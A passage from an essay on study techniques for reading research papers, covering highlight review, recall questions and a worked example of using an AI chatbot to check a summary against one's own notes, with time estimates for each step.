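Readwise also shows people their old highlights at intervals. In his notes on *Readwise*, last updated in 2023, Andy Matuschak describes two ways to use this feature. By default, readers see a selection of highlights each day and choose whether each should come back sooner or later. They can also turn a highlight into a sentence with a missing word, or into a question and answer, so that they have to recall the word or the answer. Even then, they don't record whether they remembered correctly.

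Recall cards have better support than seeing highlights again. Dunlosky and colleagues rated practice tests and spreading study over time above the other techniques they reviewed, and a recall card combines the two. Seeing a highlight again spreads out the study but involves no test. Matuschak suspects that full questions produce more understanding than fill-in-the-blank cards, but that most people won't write good questions. A passage may also need several questions. For the limitation on page nineteen, our reader might ask whom the result covers and why experienced staff might not benefit.

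Readwise makes a bigger claim, that reviewing highlights prepares the mind to notice patterns and recall the right idea at the right time. Matuschak writes in his notes that this is hard to measure, and suggests that people who keep paying for the service clearly find it valuable. They may, but that is weak evidence that the review changes how they think, because the English students found the chatbot more helpful than notes but learned less from it.

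### One session with the hybrid paper

Our reader spends an afternoon reading all forty pages with the tool closed. She then writes a short summary from memory: recruits asked more questions on fixed office days, probably because experienced colleagues were nearby, and more people with long commutes resigned. She has forgotten the half-sentence on page nineteen.

Before searching her notes, a reader writes down which ones she expects to matter, such as those on the manager's complaint and the office rota. She can then compare her guess with the tool's results. If the complaint comes up first, she will know she had remembered it unaided.

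She opens the tool only now. She pastes in her summary and asks which of her notes support it, which contradict it, and what limits the authors place on the main result, with exact quotations and page numbers. To improve the search for contradictions, she tells the model to first imagine a note that contradicts the summary and then search for notes like it. The model returns the manager's complaint, a note about Tuesday meetings, the note on quiet starters and the half-sentence from page nineteen.

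She opens each one. The note about Tuesday meetings has nothing to do with recruits, so she rejects it. The note on quiet starters seems to conflict with the paper, but it describes an open-plan room. She looks up the trial's methods and finds that its teams sat in small offices, so both findings could be true. On page nineteen, she reads that the result may hold only for staff who joined in the past year. She corrects her summary in her own words and writes a question about the limitation to answer next week.

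The times below are estimates, and her reading time is the two hours she normally needs.

| Step | Minutes | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read without the tool | 120 | Tested on short documents | People with enough time tended to write better essays if they started alone |
| Write a summary from memory | 10 | Inferred | Notes beat a chatbot in the English trial, but students could see the text while taking them |
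| Guess which old notes apply | 5 | Inferred | People remember connections better when they make them themselves (the generation effect) |
| Ask for links and contradictions | 5 | Untested with a reader's own notes | Late help made essays more balanced |
| Check them in the text | 10 | Untested | It can expose false links and missing limits, but nobody has measured what readers gain |
| Write a question, to answer a week later | 5 | Tested in other settings | Practice tests and spaced study both improve memory |

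Nobody has tested the whole sequence. Each step might add some benefit, or the later ones might add little once she has read closely and written a summary. The small experiment by Profeti and Pinzauti suggests she might have done better to see a short summary before reading, though that would have made it harder to tell what she had understood for herself.

The extra steps take 35 minutes per paper, so with 20 hours a month for reading, she would get through seven or eight papers instead of ten. The extra time seems reasonable for a paper she has to advise a manager about, but not for one she is reading out of curiosity. For that paper, the summary and the question alone would take 15 minutes.

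If the meeting with the manager is in ten minutes and she hasn't opened the paper, she should probably use the chatbot first. The people who had only ten minutes for the water documents did best when they had the chatbot from the start. She could ask for the main result and its limits, with page numbers, and spend the remaining time reading those pages.
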